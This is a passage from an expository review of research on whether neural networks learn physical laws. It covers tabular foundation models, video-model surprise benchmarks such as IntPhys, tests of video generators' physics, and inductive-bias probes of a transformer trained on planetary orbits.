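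Some tests go further and introduce new kinds of object. The same researchers dropped hippo-shaped lumps of water and goop into a scene, but only the shapes were new. *Learning to Simulate Unseen Physical Systems with Graph Neural Networks (2022)* reports that a graph network given each material's physical parameters made good predictions for materials absent from training. The method represents a new material as new values of known parameters, so it would not help with a material that needed a parameter the network had not been given.

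### Tables of physical data

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to networks trained to fill in tables. Given some complete rows, these networks predict the missing entries in others without further training. The researchers generated tables from 316 physical equations, including textbook formulas, rearranged versions of them and formulas with new terms. They compared four pretrained networks with six conventional methods, both inside and outside the ranges covered by the complete rows. If a variable ran from 1 to 3 in those rows, it could run from 0 to 4 in the outside test.

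The best pretrained network, TabPFN-3, outperformed its competitors almost everywhere, even after the researchers tuned them. Outside the sampled ranges, the rankings were closer together because the methods failed in similar ways, so a good rank there does not mean a good prediction.

In one example, the networks received 200 exact readings of a damped oscillator between times 0 and 2 and had to predict its motion up to time 6. All four reproduced the oscillation up to time 2, but their predictions flattened out within about half a period after that. TabICLv2 spread its prediction over wave-like bands, but when the true curve was shifted to 201 different positions in time, the correct position ranked only 98th in matching those bands.

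Many curves pass through the same 200 points, so continuing the oscillation requires an inductive bias towards that kind of motion. None of the four networks had trained on tables generated by a physical law with continuous values. Their failure suggests that general training on tables doesn't provide this bias, but it doesn't show whether training on physics would.

Tenachi and colleagues also tested whether the networks use units. Suppose a pendulum's period depends only on its length $\ell$, its mass $m$ and the acceleration of gravity $g$. The only combination of these with units of time is $\sqrt{\ell/g}$, so the period must be a constant times $\sqrt{\ell/g}$, and the mass cannot matter. A network that used this structure would have to learn only one number from the three columns of data. In general, its error should depend on how many independent unit-free combinations the inputs allow,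 but for every model the error varied with the number of columns. The tables contained only numbers, without units, so the networks would have had to infer the structure from the values alone.

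## Do video models recognise physically impossible events?

A network trained on video receives pixels without the objects' positions or masses, so its predictions are hard to compare with a known state. Researchers often test such networks with a method borrowed from studies of infants, who can't report their predictions either. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, an infant watches two similar scenes, one of which shows something impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out the other side in one scene, but never reappear in the other. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing.

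### Prediction error as surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the version for video models. The model receives the first few frames of a clip and predicts what follows. Its "surprise" at time $t$ is the distance between the prediction $\hat z_t$ and a description $z_t$ of the frames that really follow:

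$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_1.$$

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Averaging $S_t$ over the clip gives a single number, $S$. For $N$ pairs of clips, the pairwise accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[S(\text{impossible}_i) > S(\text{possible}_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

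| Pair | Surprise, possible clip | Surprise, impossible clip | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | No |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Yes |

The accuracy is 75 per cent. But the possible clip in pair 2 has higher surprise than the impossible clips in pairs 1 and 4, because some scenes are harder to predict. No single cut-off classifies more than five of the eight clips correctly.

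In one of Garrido and colleagues' tests, making an object vanish or appear raised the average surprise by about 0.008, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016 across individual clips. Comparing two clips of the same scene removes most of this variation.

The clips in a matched pair can still differ in ways unrelated to physics. For example, a clip in which a ball disappears also contains less motion. The IntPhys benchmark therefore uses sets of four clips, as does its successor. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ball rolling down a path. The four clips show the ball rolling straight on or suddenly changing course, with and without a brick in its way. Rolling straight on is impossible when the brick is there, and changing course is impossible when it isn't. A model whose surprise depended only on the ball's path would get one pair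 right and the other wrong, scoring 50 per cent.

### Objects, features and pixels

IntPhys uses simple computer-generated scenes to test three principles: objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere (permanence), they don't change shape (constancy), and they move along unbroken paths (continuity). The training clips show only possible events (*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, 2026), so a model can't learn from labelled violations.

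Several early systems had the idea of an object built in. The best known is PLATO, which Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues presented in 2022. It received masks showing which pixels belonged to which object, represented each object separately, and predicted how these representations would change. The team also released the Physical Concepts dataset of possible and impossible clips, and reported that PLATO's success depended critically on the object representations. Because PLATO was given the masks, however, it didn't have to discover that the world contains objects.

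Garrido and colleagues tested whether a network could do without this help. V-JEPA has two parts: an encoder, which turns a video into features (lists of numbers describing small patches), and a predictor, which fills in the features of hidden parts. Because the error is measured on features, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves. They trained V-JEPA on about two million ordinary videos and tested it without further training.

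V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys and 66 per cent on GRASP, which both use simulated video, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses real video. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above networks with random weights. So did two multimodal language models, which take video as input and answer in text. Garrido and colleagues concluded that predicting in a learned feature space is enough to acquire intuitive physics, without innate knowledge of objects.

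The experiments support part of that conclusion. Versions of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property, so the result didn't depend on an enormous dataset. But V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 differ in their training data as well as in what they predict, and the language models had a different task, because they had to name the impossible clip in words. Bordes and colleagues later found that Cosmos, a generator that predicts compressed images, scored 85 per cent on IntPhys. The gap between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 therefore can't be attributed to pixel prediction alone.

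V-JEPA was also weak on events involving two objects. On GRASP, its accuracy for collisions and for solidity (the rule that objects can't pass through each other) was not significantly better than that of untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the low frame rate or the rarity of such events in the training videos may explain this.

### A harder test

IntPhys 2 contains 1,416 clips in photorealistic settings, some with a moving camera. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracies from Bordes and colleagues.

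| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed images | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Humans | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

If anything, the scores for the main set overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The human participants had a harder task than the models because they judged clips one at a time, after watching ten physically possible clips as a warm-up.

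Limited memory may explain part of the drop. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at once and the clips last about ten seconds, so an object may leave the model's input before it should reappear. If that happens, the object's absence can't raise the model's prediction error, even if the model has learned object permanence.

Later results are only a little better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the activations of video generators and encoders to separate possible from impossible clips, and the probes were roughly 55 to 68 per cent accurate on IntPhys 2. The information was weak even when researchers looked for it directly in the activations instead of relying on prediction error.

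*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different test, IntPhys-X, in which a model matches silent clips with sounds. On its basic tasks, such as matching the number of impacts seen to the number heard, Google's Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3 per cent and the researchers' own JEP-AV averaged 65.5 per cent.

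In one of the harder tasks, a ball is hidden under one of three cups. The model is first given the sound that goes with each swap, then only the sounds of three or four more swaps. It must work out where the ball ends up, which requires tracking the ball's position through each swap. Gemini-4 Argon scored 50.8 per cent and people scored 84.4 per cent.

### What else raises the error

Surprise can also reflect flaws in the test clips. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could sometimes do well on GRASP by picking up spurious features. On the clips about support, 20 networks with random weights averaged 58 per cent, and their scores varied widely.

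Untrained networks scored only about 51 per cent on IntPhys, so flaws of this kind are unlikely to explain V-JEPA's 98 per cent. However, this comparison can't rule out a flaw that raises the error only in trained networks.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) separated the physics of an event from its appearance more directly. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. For each setting, they made one clip where the sphere stopped at platform height and one where it kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error for stopping in both settings, so its error depended on how the sphere moved rather than on whether that movement was physically possible. Averaging the results across the two settings could have made this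 look like a weak understanding of support.

A single cut-off that Hristov and colleagues fitted on separate scenes flagged about 69 per cent of the possible clips as impossible. In other videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error without changing the events.

A model can correctly pick out the impossible clip because of differences away from the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches of each frame where the violation was visible and compared the prediction error there with the error over the whole frame. They used PLATO's Physical Concepts clips and, in one test, a V-JEPA model early in its training on video from cameras worn by young children. The usual whole-frame score was correct for 66 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those 66, the error in the marked patches gave the wrong answer, and differences elsewhere in the frame produced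 the right one. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, so the problem is more serious for some models than for others. Checking where the error occurs takes little work once someone has marked the clips.

### Permanence without a force law

If all these flaws were repaired, a model that scored 100 per cent would have learned that objects persist, keep their shape and move along unbroken paths. These regularities are real and useful, but they hold under almost any law of motion. Balls would still not vanish behind screens if gravity were half as strong or fell off with the cube of distance.

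The gravity tests are also qualitative. GRASP includes clips in which an unsupported object either falls or does not, and V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on support and 75 per cent on gravity. Neither score measures whether the model predicts the right acceleration. A matched pair of clips could test that by showing one ball falling with constant acceleration and another falling at constant speed. Success on such pairs would be closer to evidence that the model has learned a law, though it could still pass by recognising what a falling object typically looks like.

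### Copying the nearest case

Video generators produce their own footage, so researchers can measure the motion in it. This also avoids having to adapt the surprise test to them. *LikePhys* (2025) points out that such an adaptation is hard for text-to-video generators, because they may be unable to take in the opening frames.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How far is video generation from world model*, trained video generators on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. Because the simulator followed known equations, the researchers could compare the speeds in the generated videos with the correct speeds. The generators did very well within the range of sizes and speeds used in training but failed outside it. Larger models and more data did not fix this failure.

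When a new case resembled several training cases in different ways, the generators tended to follow the one that matched in colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a blue ball into a blue square. Colour doesn't affect how a ball moves and speed does, so a network that had learned the equations would not put colour ahead of speed. Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators were imitating the closest training example. They trained their models from scratch on a few kinds of simple motion, which makes this explanation easy to test, but generators trained on millions of varied videos may work differently.

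### Realism and physical accuracy

Physics-IQ makes a similar comparison for large commercial and open generators, using videos of real experiments. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) filmed 66 set-ups involving solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. They recorded each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives a description and the opening of the video (for many generators, just the frame at three seconds) and must produce the remaining five seconds.

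The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. For the "where" part, it divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. Two real takes of the same experiment never match perfectly, so their overlap serves as the standard. If a generated video and the real one overlap by 0.3, and the two real takes overlap by 0.6, the generator has reached half of that standard.

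Motamed and colleagues found that the visual realism of generated videos was largely uncorrelated with their physical accuracy. A generator whose videos look convincing may therefore be no better at predicting what happens than one whose videos look artificial.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) set out to correct defects in the benchmark. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one test, a rubber duck was supposed to sit still on a table, but the generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched it. This breaks no physical law but counts as an error. Wan 2.2 did not add the hand when it was given an improved description.

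The corrections changed the ranking of six recent generators considerably (the rank correlation between old and new was 0.46). Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and OpenAI's Sora 2 rose from last to fifth. Small differences in the original scores are therefore poor evidence about physics. The corrected version still compares each video with one particular outcome, so a video that shows a different outcome scores lower even if it obeys the same laws.

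### Measuring laws in generated videos

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that directly tests whether generated videos obey physical laws. Eight generators each made four videos for each of 40 tasks, 1,280 in all. Each task supplied a starting image and a description of what should happen. Software then tracked the objects and checked a relation that should hold whatever the scale of the picture. For two pendulums, for example, the square of the ratio of their periods should equal the ratio of their lengths.

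Each video receives a consistency score $C$, for whether the required objects and events are visible, and a physics score $P$, both out of 100. The total is

$$S = 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P,$$

except that $P$ counts as zero if $C$ is below 80. A video with perfect consistency and no correct physics would score 15. The table shows the two best generators on some of the tasks.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
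|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Bounces that lose height | 90.8 | 88.2 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 |

The other six generators averaged between 18.8 and 42.5. To check the measurements, Gao and colleagues also made 480 simple animations that obeyed the laws, which received an average physics score of 97.5. Faulty formulas are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the generators' low scores, although tracking objects is harder in realistic video than in clean animation. The scores ranked pairs of videos in the same order as a human rater in 52 per cent of cases, while human raters agreed with each other in 57 per cent.

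All eight generators scored above 93 on the connected vessels. The correct result is a still picture with the liquid at the same height on both sides, which a generator could have learned from images without learning anything about pressure. Free fall depends on timing, since an object falling from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7 over successive equal intervals. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the benchmark, shows two examples in which the ball instead falls at a nearly constant speed, covering almost equal distances in each interval.

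Some of the zeros came from videos that didn't follow the instruction. MiniMax H3 scored zero on the melting ice because its ice didn't melt, which left the physics untested. The low free-fall scores have a different cause. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the physics score averaged only 13.9 out of 100 because the ball fell with the wrong motion.

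## Does a transformer that predicts orbits adapt as if it knew Newton's law?

Orbits are easier to study than video because the experimenter knows the exact state behind every observation. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on new tasks, including predicting the gravitational force, but it predicted the force badly. They concluded that it had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of Newtonian mechanics. That conclusion depends on how much we can infer from a failure after fine-tuning about what the network had already learned.

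### Inductive bias as evidence

Suppose a learner sees three inputs with outputs 0, 1 and 0 and must guess the output for a fourth. If every function is equally likely, half of those that fit the three examples give 0 for the fourth and half give 1, so no method of guessing beats any other on average. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalizes this argument. A learner can beat chance only on the kinds of function it tends to choose when several fit the data, a tendency called its inductive bias.

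A physicist given a few readings from two orbiting bodies will assume that the readings depend on the bodies' state, meaning their positions, velocities and masses. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate from limited data in the same way. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests this by fine-tuning the network on many small, invented datasets whose outputs depend only on the state. Many functions of the state fit each dataset, so the probe checks only whether the network's predictions are a function of the state, not whether they match a particular one. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't use the network's activations.

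### Two squares and four sequences

If a system has a finite number of states and the outputs are 0 or 1, two scores are enough. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $m_D(x)$ the network's output for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$

the chance that two inputs in the same state receive the same output. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

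$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big],$$

the chance that two inputs in different states receive different outputs.

For a toy case, imagine a counter that starts on the first of two squares. The inputs are four sequences of moves:

- $a$: stay (ends on square 1)
- $b$: right, left (ends on square 1)
- $c$: right (ends on square 2)
- $d$: stay, right (ends on square 2)

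Each dataset labels each square 0 or 1 at random, so there are four equally likely labellings. Suppose a learner trains on other sequences and picks up a shortcut: any sequence containing "right" ends on square 2. It then gets $b$ wrong and gives these outputs:

| Labels of squares 1 and 2 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
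| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the two same-state pairs, $a$ and $b$ agree in two rows, and $c$ and $d$ agree in all four. The pairs agree in 6 of 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.75. Of the 16 comparisons between different squares, 12 agree and 4 disagree, so D-IB is 4/16, or 0.25.

A learner that tracked the square perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because the two squares share a label in half of the datasets. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the toy case, this means doubling D-IB, and subtracting 0.5 from R-IB before doubling it.

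| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the square | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks for any "right" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why neither score is enough alone.

### Comparison with an oracle

Planets have a continuous range of states, and two orbits almost never share one exactly. For such cases the probe uses extrapolative predictability, which measures how well the network's output for one input predicts its output for another:

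$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal H}\, \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(m_D(x_i)),\, m_D(x_j)\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ measures error, and $h$ is a function, chosen from a set $\mathcal H$, that predicts one output from the other. In the orbit experiment, $h$ leaves the output unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared difference. If one fine-tuned copy of the network outputs 0.3 and 0.5 for two orbits, and another outputs 0.8 and 0.6 for the same orbits, both squared differences are 0.04 and $\hat I$ is −0.04. Values closer to zero mean that the network treats the two orbits as more alike.

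The standard for comparison is an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state and fits the same datasets. Its predictability, $I^*$, shows how alike two orbits should look to a learner that relies on the state. The probe collects pairs with similar values of $I^*$ and averages the network's values over them:

$$\text{IB}(B) = \operatorname{mean}\big\{\hat I(x, x') : I^*(x, x') \in B\big\},$$

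where $B$ is a narrow range of values of $I^*$.

On a graph of the network's averages against the oracle's, a network that generalised like the oracle would lie on the 45-degree line.

### Ten million solar systems

The training data consisted of 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each solar system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, each between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on one another and calculated the paths from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Every planet in the data therefore follows an exact ellipse, and its next position can always be predicted without calculating a force.

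The transformer had 109 million parameters, and its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would give an $R^2$ of about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and still about a thousand times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

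For the inductive bias probe, the researchers created 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The output was a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state (the masses, relative position and relative velocity), with different weights in each dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits with very different states, and different outputs for orbits with very similar states.

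### Five formulas for one force

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. In one test, it received the force vectors at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets and predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, the transformer learned to predict the size of the force. Its training data covered 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. The researchers used symbolic regression to look for a formula connecting its predictions to the true distance $r$, planet mass $m_1$ and star mass $m_2$. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies. In the correct formula, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$.

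| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{1.45+\sin(1/\sin(r-0.24))}{m_2+1/r}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

As a control, they ran the same search on an oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar labelled states. The search recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so it works when the predictions are good.

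Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for that. All five describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set. Some of the formulas barely describe a relationship. Because $m_1$ is in solar masses and never exceeds 0.001, the second formula equals 0.5403 for every planet. In the third, $0.48/m_1$ ranges from 480 to 4.8 million, so a tiny difference in mass can change the result to almost any value between 0.54 and 1.

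A search that must return some formula could easily produce results like these even if the predictions had no simple pattern. The results are good evidence that the predictions did not follow $m_1 m_2/r^2$, but they don't show that the network had learned five other laws. A useful further control would be to add errors as large as the network's to the correct forces and run the same search on those.

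### Language models with ten known forces

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other positions. The prompt described the orbit but called the forces only "outcomes".

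Newton's law makes this easy because the masses don't change, so the force is $k/r^2$ for some constant $k$. In the published example, the force is $2.9077\times10^{-5}$ when the planet is at $(-26.06, -7.01)$. The squared distance there is 728.26, so $k = 0.02118$. At $(-26.04, -7.08)$, the formula gives $2.9079\times10^{-5}$, within 0.05 per cent of the true value.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. But these models had trained on large amounts of text about physics, so it is more likely that they had learned the law and failed to recognise that it applied to the new task.

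### Squares, boards and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues used R-IB and D-IB on two simpler systems. One was a lattice, a line of two to five squares along which a counter moves. The other was the board game Othello, whose state is the arrangement of discs on an 8 × 8 board. They trained transformers and four types of network that carry a running summary from each step to the next (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). The networks' top predictions were legal moves every time on the five-square lattice and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

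The table gives the rescaled scores after fine-tuning on random labels, with five squares in the lattice.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

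Scores on the lattice were high with two squares and fell as the number of squares grew.

The networks were more likely to treat two different Othello boards as alike when the boards allowed exactly the same next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five designs showed a gap in this direction on both systems. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

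Training on the next move encourages this, because a network needs only enough information about the board to determine which moves can come next. The full state matters for later moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, based its tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which treats two sequences as equivalent only if they allow the same continuations of every length. Similarly, a network that predicts planets' positions does not need to distinguish a heavier planet from a lighter one on the same orbit.

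The Othello results also raise a problem for the probe. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent on a new task, predicting which colour has more discs, and helped on two other tasks that depend on the board. But it left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB, which would suggest that the transformer had learned nothing useful about the board.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on these three tasks, with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published accuracies and their combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), gives the same sizes with minus signs, meaning that networks with higher scores were less accurate. The untrained RNN has an extreme score, but the correlations stay negative without it, between −0.43 and −0.55. In Othello, the probe was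 a poor guide to how well a network would adapt to these tasks.

### The planet's missing mass

Part of the difficulty with orbits is that a planet's trajectory determines its acceleration but not the force on it. A light planet's path depends on the star's mass $M$ and almost not at all on the planet's own mass $m$. The planet's mass shows up only in the small circle that the star makes around the common centre of mass, which has a radius of about $a\,m/M$, where $a$ is the distance between the two bodies.

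For almost every system, the planet's mass cannot be identified from the positions the network received, because the star moves too little. The coordinates were in bins of $100/7000 \approx 0.014$ astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Jupiter moves the Sun in a circle of radius 0.005 AU, about a third of a bin. The largest circle the sampling ranges allow has a radius of 0.084 AU, or six bins, for a star of half a solar mass with a planet of 0.001 solar masses 42 AU away. But only about 4 per cent of planets drawn from those ranges could move their star back and forth by more than one bin, and Vafa and colleagues describe the star's movement as negligible.

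This matters most when the network must predict the size of the force, because the planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000. The network gets two labelled points from each test system, and one known force is enough to fix the constant in $k/r^2$. But to use those points, it would have to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 systems in its weights during fine-tuning. The oracle received the masses directly, so the comparison makes the network look worse than it should. The forces can also differ by a factor of about two billion, and training on squared error gives almost all the weight to the largest.

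Missing masses can't explain the poor predictions of the force vectors on the Sun's planets, because the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1, which removes the mass. The scaled force on the Earth varies only between about 0.94 and 1, so a network could do well for the Earth just by pointing each vector at the Sun.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move noticeably. Its score on the probe was still poor, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to $m_1 e^{-r}$. This weakens the objection about mass but doesn't remove it, because the bodies had at most a hundredth of the Sun's mass and so moved slowly. Two bodies 20 AU apart with a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses take about 900 years to complete an orbit, and they move relative to each other by only a fifth of a bin in a week.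 The researchers recorded half of the original sequences at weekly intervals, and if they did the same here, many sequences would contain little information about the masses.

### What fine-tuning can miss

The 100 synthetic tasks suggest that a network can adapt poorly without lacking the relevant knowledge. Each task's output was a weighted sum of masses, positions and velocities. The input contains the positions and, in effect, the velocities, and the transformer could hardly have predicted the next position so accurately without some equivalent of both. Fine-tuning on 100 examples therefore seems to have failed to draw on information that the network already used.

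A mathematical model shows how this can happen. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied simple networks that calculate a weighted sum of their inputs, with each weight $\beta_i$ the product of two trainable numbers. When many sets of weights fit the new task, the initial size of those numbers determines which one fine-tuning selects. In one extreme case it minimises

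$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{\text{pre}}|},$$

where $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the weight after pretraining. Inputs that were important in pretraining are then cheap to use again. In another extreme case it minimises $\sum_i \beta_i^2$, and pretraining has no influence at all. The theory covers only these simple networks, though Anguita and colleagues found that the same initial settings also affected fine-tuning in image classifiers and small transformers.

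Fine-tuning can also damage what a network has learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predicted forces correlated with the true forces at 0.91, while the fully fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the activations. The star had the same mass in every fine-tuning example, and Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data made the network more likely to discard quantities the task no longer required.

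The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 probably overstates the damage in the original experiment. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that worked best for Vafa and colleagues, and larger steps change a network more. The probe also had 10,000 training examples from the varied pretraining data, while fine-tuning used a narrower set. The comparison lacks a network with random weights, which could show how much of the 0.91 came from pretraining. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output combined $0.1/r^2$ with a sine term, so Newton's law was only partially recovered.

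The experiment shows that a network can contain information about force and still predict forces badly after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also produce good predictions from a network whose frozen activations gave poor ones. On simulated supernovae, the frozen network's activations gave a correlation of only about 0.2 with the energy, but full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. Good results after fine-tuning may therefore reflect what the network learned during fine-tuning.

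Vafa and colleagues can accept much of this, because they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into a prediction function. A scientist who fine-tunes the orbit transformer gets inaccurate force predictions whether knowledge of Newton's law is absent from the network or present but unused. Changing the network may help. Liu and colleagues point to how coordinates are divided into tokens and to the length of the context. A graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in has recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

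To use failed fine-tuning as evidence that a transformer does not calculate the force, researchers would also need to test the procedure on a transformer that they know does. If the same fine-tuning made that network output correct forces, the ordinary orbit predictor's failure would be much stronger evidence. The oracle can't serve as this control, because it is a nearest-neighbour program that receives the true state and undergoes no fine-tuning.

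## Can changes in design or training lead a transformer to Newtonian forces?

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits, but it adapted badly to predicting forces. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in its design. They changed how it receives coordinates, added errors to its training inputs, and limited how many past positions it could use. When it could use only two past positions, a probe could recover the force from its activations almost exactly.

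### Seven thousand unrelated symbols

The original transformer represented each of the 7,000 bins on an axis from −50 to 50 AU with a list of 768 numbers that started out random. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the published network and recovered the bins' coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of 29 AU, so the probe's typical error was about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Plotted with the probe's coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds.

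Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", because a network can't calculate an inverse-square force without accurate distances. That is too strong, because the same network predicts the next position with an error far below 11 AU and so must have accurate coordinates in some form that the probe misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map nonlinearly.

They also trained small transformers on sine waves and measured how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

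$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Halving the number of bins cuts $1 - R^2$ by a factor of 2.5, and doubling the data cuts it by a factor of 2.2. More data helps less as the dataset grows, and fewer, wider bins make the predictions coarser, so the best number of bins is a compromise.

### Continuous coordinates and noisy inputs

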